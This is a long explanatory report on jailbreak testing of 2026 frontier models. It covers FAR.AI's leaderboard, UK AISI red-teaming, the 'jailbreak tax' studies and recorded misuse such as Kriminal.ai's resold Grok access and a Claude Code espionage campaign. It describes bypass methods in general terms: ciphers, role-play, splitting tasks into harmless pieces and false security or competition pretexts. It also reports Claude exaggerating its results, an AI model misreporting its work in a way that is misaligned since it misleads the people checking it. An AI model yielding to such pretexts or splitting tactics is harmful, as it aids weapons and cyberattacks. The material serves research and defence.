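Each attack was used to make harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were technical requests with little or no legitimate use, reviewed by outside experts. The other half stated a harmful aim more openly. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain (54 of 72).

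To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped it from any domain where it failed more than half the time. The team then tried the remaining attacks on all 72. The first stage alone took 60,000 attempts on each model.

Three automated graders judged whether an answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful detail. FAR.AI's staff checked the graders against 600 answers they had labelled by hand. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes.

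Because the graders miss some successes, the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak is stricter than it looks. If they missed successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on every request would score only about 76%. In biology, where they missed about a third of successes, it would score about 67% and not count as universal. The miss rate probably varies, since a very effective jailbreak should produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise, and ten attacks passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high, and they exclude attacks that work only half the time.

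### Results by developer

These are the results for each developer's latest model. The counts cover jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
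| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The attacks also produced no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These models' resistance to the attacks therefore didn't depend on the safeguards that the two companies added for their summer releases.

Experience made a big difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in some domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly had more success with weaknesses that the random search had already found. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods ranked the weaknesses in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). A low-effort random test is therefore a good guide to where a skilled attacker would succeed, at least with attacks of this kind.

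A company's safeguards can also be strong in one domain and weak in another. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 and sometimes did worse. Finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24.

FAR.AI overstated one result in its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology.

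Finding no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Sol in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so hundreds of thousands of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. Someone without the software would have to build it, and would also have to avoid a ban while sending thousands of requests about weapons.

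Fable 5 had a further advantage in biology because, in mid-July, Anthropic had not yet narrowed its broad block on biology questions. FAR.AI counted only how models handled harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have ranked first. The July result doesn't cover the version that people have used since August.

F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* gives some support to FAR.AI's low ranking of Grok 4.5. On F5 Labs' index, where higher is better, Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, the lowest on the August leaderboard, while Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28. F5 Labs belongs to a company that sells security products.

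### What the Minimal Standard requires

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered attack from FAR.AI's collection can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The 75% threshold defines "reliably" in practice, but "easily discovered" is more open to interpretation.

The Standard sets an outcome and lets developers choose how to reach it. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers:

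- monitoring the model's reasoning before it answers;
- detectors that read its internal activity;
- separate filters on requests and answers;
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

They also advise developers to test combinations of attack techniques, because a model may resist each one alone but fail when an attacker combines them. The strongest safeguards they tested took more than a year to develop, and developers have publicly described the methods.

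The Standard sets a low bar on purpose. It leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and FAR.AI didn't test agentic tasks. A specialist may still find it easy to jailbreak a model that meets the Standard. Failing it supports a much firmer conclusion, that the model lacks protection against attacks that competitors already block.

A developer could improve its score without improving its safeguards much. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. A company could use that report to block only the listed combinations and leave similar ones working. FAR.AI plans to revise the Standard as attacks and defences change, and new attacks would be the best test of whether a fix works beyond the listed combinations.

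Xander Davies of UK AISI reported similarly uneven results in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He said every system his team had tested was still vulnerable, but the effort needed to jailbreak them varied greatly. In one comparison, it took five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

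Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so developers can't count on smarter models being harder to jailbreak. They have to spend money and staff time on jailbreak resistance, and FAR.AI's results suggest that by July some had spent far more than others.

### Why UK AISI succeeded where FAR.AI failed

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 in April and for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing up to its launch on 9 July. FAR.AI found none for either model. OpenAI had two months between the two teams' tests to improve GPT-5.5's safeguards, but only days to improve Sol's, and UK AISI expected further testing of Sol to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had just fixed. The difference in results must therefore come mostly from how the two teams worked.

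| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An ordinary customer's | Grey-box: for Sol, the policies, the monitor's reasoning and live classifier results |
| Skill | One red-teamer wrote 500 attacks; software assembled the rest | A specialist team |
| Time | Two weeks of automated testing, across seven models | Often hours for a first jailbreak, days for harder tasks |
| Method | Attacks fixed in advance | Attacks revised after each failure |
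| Success | At least 54 of 72 chat requests in one domain | Prohibited cyber help across many requests, including agentic tasks |

Inside information helps red-teamers find attacks faster. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government red-teamers direct access to classifier scores so they could refine their attacks, and kept in daily contact with them at critical times.

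But revising the attack may matter even more than the inside information. In Anthropic's tests in June, an automated attacker that could retry and change its approach completed 57% of short cyber tasks on Opus 4.8, the model for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts. The success criteria explain part of the gap, since completing a task once is easier than getting answers to three-quarters of a list. Even so, a fixed list of attacks can miss a lot. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models. They left out adaptive methods, one of which Davies helped to develop, because running them on every request would have cost too much.

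0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, tried its stock of known jailbreaks on three generations of Claude. Writing for 0DIN in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The June recall cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum.

Hall counted any jailbreak that worked, universal or not, so the 11 don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of zero universal jailbreaks. They show that some ready-made attacks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Before the launch, another tester had tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable 5 without success. 0DIN's stock probably included lesser-known techniques, which developers had less chance to block.

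FAR.AI's result better indicates what an amateur using public techniques could do, while UK AISI's better indicates what a determined specialist could do. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had apparently made their models too hard for most amateurs to jailbreak, but amateurs had a realistic chance with Google's and SpaceXAI's models. The distinction between amateurs and specialists matters less if a specialist publishes or sells a working jailbreak, because amateurs can then use it.

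Weak safeguards also matter less on a model that can't do much harm. FAR.AI checked whether answers were relevant and specific enough to use, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. A person blocked by Fable 5 could turn to Grok 4.5 for a few dollars, but would get only as much help as Grok 4.5 can give.

### Judging a bypass claimed soon after launch

Many bypass claims appear within a day or two of a launch, well before anyone can run a test like FAR.AI's. To judge such a claim, we need to know which safeguard failed, how many kinds of request the technique worked on, whether the output went beyond what people could already get, and whether anyone independent checked the result. Three well-known claims fell short on most of these criteria.

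OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and security firms claimed within a day to have bypassed its safeguards. One of them, NeuralTrust, described a conversation in which the model gave instructions for a petrol bomb. Such instructions were easy to find long before chatbots, so the output gave an attacker almost no additional help. NeuralTrust may have chosen a mild example on purpose, in which case its technique could have produced more dangerous output.

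A request for petrol bomb instructions mostly tests GPT-5's ordinary refusals, while OpenAI had built its heaviest safeguards around biological and chemical weapons. A jailbreak within one day therefore does not show that 5,000 hours of red-teaming were useless. OpenAI's own system card is better evidence about the safeguards than the petrol bomb, and it disclosed a more serious weakness. UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals, including one that got past every layer of protection.

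In February 2026 testers claimed to have bypassed Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes. This is believable, since 0DIN later found 130 known jailbreaks that worked on the newer Opus 4.7. But the 30 minutes doesn't include the time a practised team spends refining its techniques on earlier models. It also doesn't measure how many answers the team got.

The quality of the output is even harder to judge from a public claim. Instructions for a chemical or biological weapon can look detailed to a layperson and still fail at the first step, and responsible testers won't publish them in full. Readers therefore depend on a specialist who has seen the whole answer. No specialist appears to have publicly assessed the output behind the Opus 4.6 claim. Readers can reasonably believe that the testers quickly got past some of the model's safeguards, but not that they obtained a working weapon design.

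Pliny the Liberator made the broadest of the three claims on 24 July 2026, when he said he had jailbroken all the leading models. His list included Claude Opus 5. Anthropic dated that model's system card the same day, so he can't have spent long testing the public version. Anthropic had rejected a similar claim he made about Fable 5 in June.

FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol days earlier. Both findings could be true, because one forbidden answer from each company's model would be enough to say that all of them had been jailbroken, while FAR.AI required 54 from one technique in one domain. Pliny could also adjust his attacks as he went, which FAR.AI's software did not do. No independent assessment of his July outputs appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether those outputs went beyond what a search engine would find.

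The outcome of his disclosure is also unclear. No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the jailbreaks or announced a fix. On 1 September Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or the new Fable 5.1. Pliny may have been wrong, his jailbreaks may have been real but less than critical, or Anthropic may have blocked them without announcing it.

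Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that such claims are hard to resolve because researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, which companies can usually fix once they learn of them. The software industry has had a system for reporting security flaws for decades. Without a similar system for jailbreaks, a researcher who has found a serious one may announce it on social media, where it looks much like a claim from someone who has found nothing.

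Accurate findings can mislead readers who lose track of the dates. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security newsletter, put Sol's public release and UK AISI's jailbreaks in one headline and called this "the same pattern" that had forced Fable 5 offline. A reader could easily conclude that UK AISI broke Sol after its release, when it had done so before. The timing matters because a weakness that a developer has had a chance to fix is less alarming than one that is open to every user.

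### Fable 5.1 and later models

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, together with the restricted Mythos 5.1. The underlying model was better at hacking than its predecessor. With safeguards off, it produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts at the Firefox test, up from 88.4%. A complete bypass would therefore have been more useful to an attacker than one in June.

Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards resisted attack about as well as Fable 5's. Anthropic reran its automated attacker on a revised set of tasks, which included deploying ransomware, stealing data and exploiting known flaws. The attacker's success rate was 4.5% on Fable 5.1 and 4.6% on Fable 5, according to the commentator thezvi's review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

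Three companies also tested the safeguards. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked the model 200 questions and got useful information on two, both about topics that also have legitimate uses. It could get Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws in code, which Anthropic permits, but not to produce a working exploit.

Trajectory Labs got further, with its testers reporting 11 possible breaks in about 74 hours. Anthropic classed one as permitted work because the model had only found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these ended in a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical parts.

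Anthropic doesn't treat these as failures of the safeguards, since its rules allowed every request that Fable 5.1 answered. It also expects that less capable models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help, though it reports no test of this. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* similarly argues that once an attacker has cut the task into harmless pieces, the model no longer contributes the ability that makes it dangerous. This is probably right for the publicly documented flaws in the test. The argument would be less reassuring if only the strongest model could do one of the pieces.

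In June, UK AISI had made more progress against Fable 5 than any other outside team, and Anthropic published the team's findings. The September card's account of the jailbreak tests covers Anthropic's own work and the three companies, but no government tester. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence because the results don't include the team most likely to find one.

Anthropic also changed which requests are blocked. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which Fable 5 often refused to do. It still blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Anthropic expected far fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. The change helps defenders, and some requests that would have counted as minor jailbreaks in June no longer require a jailbreak.

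The model's own refusals got worse in one area, long conversations about biological weapons. When testers used the model without Anthropic's standing instructions, the share of safe responses fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. With the instructions that apply in the Claude app, it fell only from 92% to 89%. Anthropic ran both tests without its production classifiers, which it kept as strict for biology as they had been for Fable 5. When developers connect to the model directly, the classifiers now have to catch more of the harmful requests, and the model itself would be less likely to refuse if a jailbreak defeated them.

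Anthropic's statement that it had found no critical jailbreak is also narrower than it sounds. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack and universal, on a model that greatly increases an attacker's abilities. thezvi points out that the statement would be true even if Anthropic had found several jailbreaks just short of critical. thezvi still thought Fable 5.1 had no practical problem with jailbreaks so far, and the companies' results support that.

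Other developers' safeguards have changed since July too. In a later snapshot of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranked third with a score of 93.31, about 48 points above Grok 4.5's result in August. Fable 5.1 ranked seventh, slightly behind a Qwen model, so the index evidently doesn't measure exactly what FAR.AI measured. Still, Grok's gain suggests that SpaceXAI fixed much of the weakness within months, as FAR.AI had said it could. By December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had newer models, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and FAR.AI's July results can't show how well these resist jailbreaks.

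## How much capability a jailbroken model keeps

FAR.AI counted how many harmful requests a jailbroken model answered in enough detail, but a detailed answer can still be wrong. A jailbreak defeats containment only if the model still performs well afterward. In 2025 researchers found that many jailbreaks made answers much worse. By May 2026 jailbreaks mostly did not have this effect on the strongest models, at least for short questions.

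Headlines about jailbreaks tend to confuse three quantities. Unblocking is the share of prohibited requests that get past the safeguards. The 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues set for a universal jailbreak mainly measures unblocking. Answer quality is how correct and complete the answers are compared with the same model's answers without safeguards. Added harm is what an attacker can do with the answers that they couldn't do with other tools. The bypass that led to Fable 5's recall produced correct answers to blocked requests, but by Anthropic's account it added almost no harm because weaker public models could do the same work.

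### The jailbreak tax in 2025

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced that term for the loss of answer quality after a jailbreak. The loss is hard to measure directly because only an expert can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outsiders seldom have an unguarded version of the model for comparison. The team, from ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania, got around both problems by choosing questions with known answers, mainly 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and making models refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

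Some models refused because the team had instructed or retrained them to avoid the topic. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team instead relied on the model's own safety training and reworded the maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They also wrote versions with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form, so that odd wording alone would not explain a wrong answer.

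They defined the tax as the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The jailbroken accuracy covers only questions that the model answered. The team accounted for refusals separately, in the jailbreak's success rate.

Across eight jailbreaks and four models, the jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92% in maths. Jailbreaks that nearly always got an answer could still make the answers less accurate. Two of the attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The tax was about as high for the largest of three Llama models as for the smaller ones, so the researchers concluded that greater capability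 didn't reduce it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic also found large losses when it tested attacks that exploited weaknesses in its earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some of these attacks. The loss varied a lot, and Anthropic warned in January 2026 that attackers could probably find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

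### The May 2026 study

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tax still applied to stronger models. All four authors work at Anthropic and studied only its models. The result is inconvenient for the company, which had used the tax in its own case for safety, so there is little reason to suspect that they exaggerated it. But they withheld the full jailbreaks to prevent misuse, so outsiders would find the experiment hard to repeat.

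The team used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, government red-teamers in Britain and the United States, and published research. Nineteen disguised the text with a cipher, and the other nine used methods such as role-play. The five models ranged from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which the team also ran at maximum thinking effort.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science tests, four of them on biology. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the normal score. Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, they counted every question when calculating accuracy, so refusals and unreadable replies lowered the score, which if anything overstates the loss of quality.

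The table gives normal accuracy, then average accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP: biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT: virology troubleshooting | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
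| ProtocolQA: faulty lab protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios: multi-step DNA cloning | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus 4.6's 7.7% average loss comes from CloningScenarios, where it lost 25%. Without that test, its average loss was 3.5%. The models' scores on CloningScenarios without a jailbreak are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the test had only 33 questions, so the 25% is a rough figure.

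Results on CloningScenarios also show how a percentage loss can mislead. Jailbreaking lowered the score of Opus 4.6 without extended thinking from 75.8% to 62.7%, a relative loss of 17%. With thinking at maximum effort, the relative loss rose to 25%, but the jailbroken model scored 73.2%, so an attacker would still have preferred to use thinking.

Stronger models lose less mainly because they can decode a disguised question. In a sample of transcripts from three models, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding the question successfully and answering it successfully. Haiku 4.5 often failed at this step, before it could start on the science. Nikolić and colleagues may have seen no benefit from larger models because their most damaging attacks had another AI model rewrite the prompt, and a more capable target can't recover a detail that the rewriting has lost or obscured.

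The loss in accuracy also varied by type of task. Jailbroken models lost an average of 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP, which is mostly recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, and they differ in other ways. Jailbreak length could also explain the differences. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more, and the median jailbreak added about 16,000 tokens to a cloning question but at most about 2,200 to a question from any other test.

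### The jailbreaks that get through

The capability loss that matters is the one caused by the best jailbreak that works, not the average across all 28. Most of the 28 could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the loss they cause hardly matters.

Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that Davies of UK AISI helped develop, with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that had these classifiers. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the exchanges went unblocked, and accuracy on the science tests fell by less than 5%. At maximum thinking effort, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. The next-best method got 84% of exchanges through on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%.

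The team tested 135 variants of the attack and found no evidence that attackers must sacrifice answer quality to evade a better classifier. Variants that evaded the classifier more completely did no more damage to the answers (a correlation of −0.07). OpenAI's best automated jailbreak likewise barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CyberGym, from 83.6% to 83.0%.

The evasion figures come from a small sample of 25 prompts, and an unblocked exchange may still contain a refusal or a wrong answer. The tests also used the classifiers that were in place before Fable 5, whose safeguards held up better in later tests.

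### One jailbreak, three different numbers

Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort would normally get about 72 of 100 virology questions like those in VCT right. If an attacker asked these questions using Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the classifiers would let through 92 of them, the lowest rate in the study.

If the jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy by 2%, the attacker gets correct answers to about 70.5% of those 92 questions, or 65. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model without these classifiers, got 58.3% right in the study with no jailbreak. The bypass therefore gives the attacker about seven more correct answers per 100 questions than the older model would, assuming the older model's ordinary refusals were easy to overcome.

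A journalist could accurately report that the jailbreak unblocks 92% of requests, that it preserves 98% of the model's accuracy, or that it yields 11% more correct answers than an older model. The last figure is closest to added harm but doesn't measure it, because the seven extra answers might be trivial or might be the difficult ones on which the whole project depends. The attacker could also resend the eight blocked questions, at some risk of a ban.

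The example applies a block rate measured on harmful prompts to harmless test questions. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy only on harmless questions, so they had to assume that accuracy would fall about as much on dangerous ones.

### Safety arguments that counted on worse answers

In May 2025, Anthropic first put strong classifiers on a model to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It expected the risk to be lower still because such a jailbreak would probably make the model's answers somewhat worse.

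Part of the evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic marked the answers by counting key details, such as a temperature or the right starting chemical. Jailbroken answers that passed averaged 4.8 points, compared with 7.0 for answers from an unguarded model.

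This is weak evidence that jailbreaking reduces a model's capability. Anthropic acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the gap probably reflects when they stopped trying as much as what the model could still do. On one of the eight questions, the passing jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones.

Anthropic's main argument rested on jailbreaks being rare and quick to fix, and the 2026 results don't overturn it. They do remove most of the extra safety margin, at least for attacks like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and they do more damage to a secondary argument about short-lived jailbreaks. Anthropic assumed that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak lasting a day or two would be of limited use. In case a short period was enough, it also pointed to the poor quality of most jailbroken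 answers. But with a current model, someone who has a good jailbreak for one day may get answers almost as good as an unguarded model's.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop assuming a jailbreak will meaningfully reduce a model's capability, unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. For Fable 5, this means assuming that anyone with a strong universal jailbreak would have most of the capability that Mythos 5 offers its vetted users. Preventing misuse then depends on blocking requests, fixing jailbreaks quickly and banning accounts.

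### Where worse answers could still matter

Long tasks may be one exception. Zhu and colleagues ran a small trial in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced this score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%. On the short questions, Opus 4.6 lost 8% to 15%.

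The team rightly calls the trial preliminary. The agents often dropped the cipher and continued in plain text, which a monitor could have caught. A more skilled attacker might also adapt the jailbreaks better and lose less capability. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced capability much more here than on short questions, but the team attributed this to how it had adapted the jailbreak. The CyberGym result is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks generally reduce capability on long tasks, since its tasks are also long.

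Laboratory work is harder to judge from multiple-choice tests, because a real experimenter doesn't have a list of answers to choose from. OpenAI thinks that a novice's main obstacle is practical skill, especially working out why an experiment has failed. On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, below the 54% that OpenAI set as its benchmark for a strong PhD scientist. It scored 48.0% on questions about unpublished lab procedures, above the equivalent benchmark of 36.4%. Even a perfect jailbreak would leave the user with a model that gets about half of such questions wrong. These errors come from the model's own limits rather than from capability lost to the jailbreak, and they will become less common as models improve.

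A small jailbreak tax could still matter to an unskilled user who can't recognise a wrong answer. Suppose a project depends on 24 answers all being right, errors are independent, and the user never notices one. The chance of success is 7.8% at Opus 4.6's normal WMDP accuracy of 89.9%, and 4.4% at its jailbroken accuracy of 87.8%. A loss of about 2 percentage points per answer therefore cuts the chance of success by more than 40%. An experienced biologist would catch many of the errors and ask again, so the tax would affect them much less.

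In its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic similarly gives a lower score for capability gain if a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work. The attacker then still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. How much protection this need for expertise gives depends on how often the model is wrong, and error rates are falling with each generation. On all five science tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort did better than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

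## Recorded misuse after public release

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an attack that used a universal jailbreak of a model its developer had gated before release. Criminals have a reason to want such a jailbreak, because a good one now gives an attacker most of what an unguarded model can do. But nearly all the recorded misuse involved older or less capable models, and the attackers seldom needed methods as sophisticated as the jailbreaks UK AISI found. They pretended to be security professionals, split their work into harmless-looking pieces or stole a paying customer's access.

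### Kriminal.ai and the trade in jailbroken access

Kriminal.ai sold a chatbot to criminals through a website that anyone could find on Google. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026 by ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, describes five plans, from a free one to one at $99 a month, with paid access starting at $12.99. Customers could buy dossiers on people for 55 to 90 cents each, cryptocurrency tracing for 12 cents, and a coding mode that put no limits on writing exploits. The top plan added four characters for jobs such as money laundering and identity fraud.

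The operators claimed to have built their own model. ThreatDown found a list of suppliers in the site's public code, with links to the pages where the operators topped up their credit with each one. Grok was listed as the main engine for all chats and agents. When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it also identified itself as Grok.

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the service's code and its chatbot's answers as independent sources that agree. They aren't fully independent, because the operators control both. But the operators had advertised that their product was not a jailbreak of someone else's model, so they had reason to hide any link to Grok, which makes the evidence of one more credible. The two sources agree only on the supplier, since the code lists versions of Grok 3 and the chatbot named Grok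 4. Neither model appears to have gone through an access gate, so the case is evidence about ordinary safeguards on public models.

The evidence linking Kriminal to Claude is weaker. Kriminal's code lists Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, but it doesn't show how the operators got access, and the chatbot didn't confirm the link. The listing could be false. Anthropic later caught another group that sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

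Kriminal's site displayed totals of more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users. Nobody has verified these numbers, and a seller is likelier to inflate them than understate them. Even if accurate, they amount to about eight messages per user and, at ten cents a message, $1,840 in total, which looks more like people trying the service out than widespread crime. ThreatDown identified the suppliers but didn't test how often Grok complied or whether its exploits worked. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 make it plausible that such a service could work as advertised.

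Jailbreaking Grok and reselling its answers both break SpaceXAI's terms of use. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported on 19 August that neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved. ThreatDown argues that such services are hard to remove because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. A payment firm, for example, sees that someone paid but not what they bought.

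This excuse is weaker for SpaceXAI because Kriminal added the same block of instructions to every request. The company could have searched its traffic for that text and closed the account. A ban would probably have disrupted Kriminal's activity without ending it, since Kriminal already used open-weight models for some tasks.

The trade in jailbroken models also predates the access gates of 2026. In 2025 The Record described services called WormGPT that sold for €60 to €100 a month, and researchers at the security firm Cato found that they were adaptations of existing models. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, another supposedly independent criminal model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The sellers rent models that are cheap and easy to jailbreak, and so far these have not been the most capable ones.

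### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The best-documented attack is a spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

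The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. These tactics got them a lot of prohibited help, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe a universal jailbreak, and nobody had restricted access to the model before its release.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the organisations affected. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so how long it ran before detection is unknown.

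Even quick detection might have come too late for the first victims. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw and two to six hours to extract a database, so the group could have stolen a victim's data within a day. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams access to some victims' networks. Those teams could have continued after the bans without using Claude.

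One obstacle for the attackers was that Claude's reports often exaggerated its results and sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its output.

### How attackers got access in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Google has also described misuse of its Gemini models. The table shows some of the ways people gained access and how long the activity is known to have lasted.

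| Attacker or user | Way around the safeguards | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Used an API key stolen from a victim | About three weeks on one key |
| A hacktivist attacking European political parties | Used stolen API keys and blended in with their owners' traffic | A month |
| A hacker using Gemini | Posed as a contestant in a hacking competition | Several weeks |
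| A bird flu researcher in a country where Anthropic offers no service | Connected through US servers and used weaker models | Several weeks |
| A missile-building group in Yemen | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | Unknown |

An API key is a code that lets a program use a model and identifies the customer account to bill. A stolen key lets an attacker get around account enforcement because the requests appear to come from a legitimate business, but the model can still refuse them. If the developer blocks the key, the attacker can switch to another.

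The false pretexts were simple. According to Google, Gemini first refused to help the hacker in the table find flaws in a system they had already broken into. It gave useful answers once the hacker claimed to be in a competition, and the hacker kept using that story. This pretext needed little technical skill and was closer to a narrow jailbreak than to anything UK AISI built.

Developers found these operations in different ways. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The company's analysts investigated the block and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude. An outside group's tip led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes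 an investigation that led from AI-written social media posts to a fake think tank.

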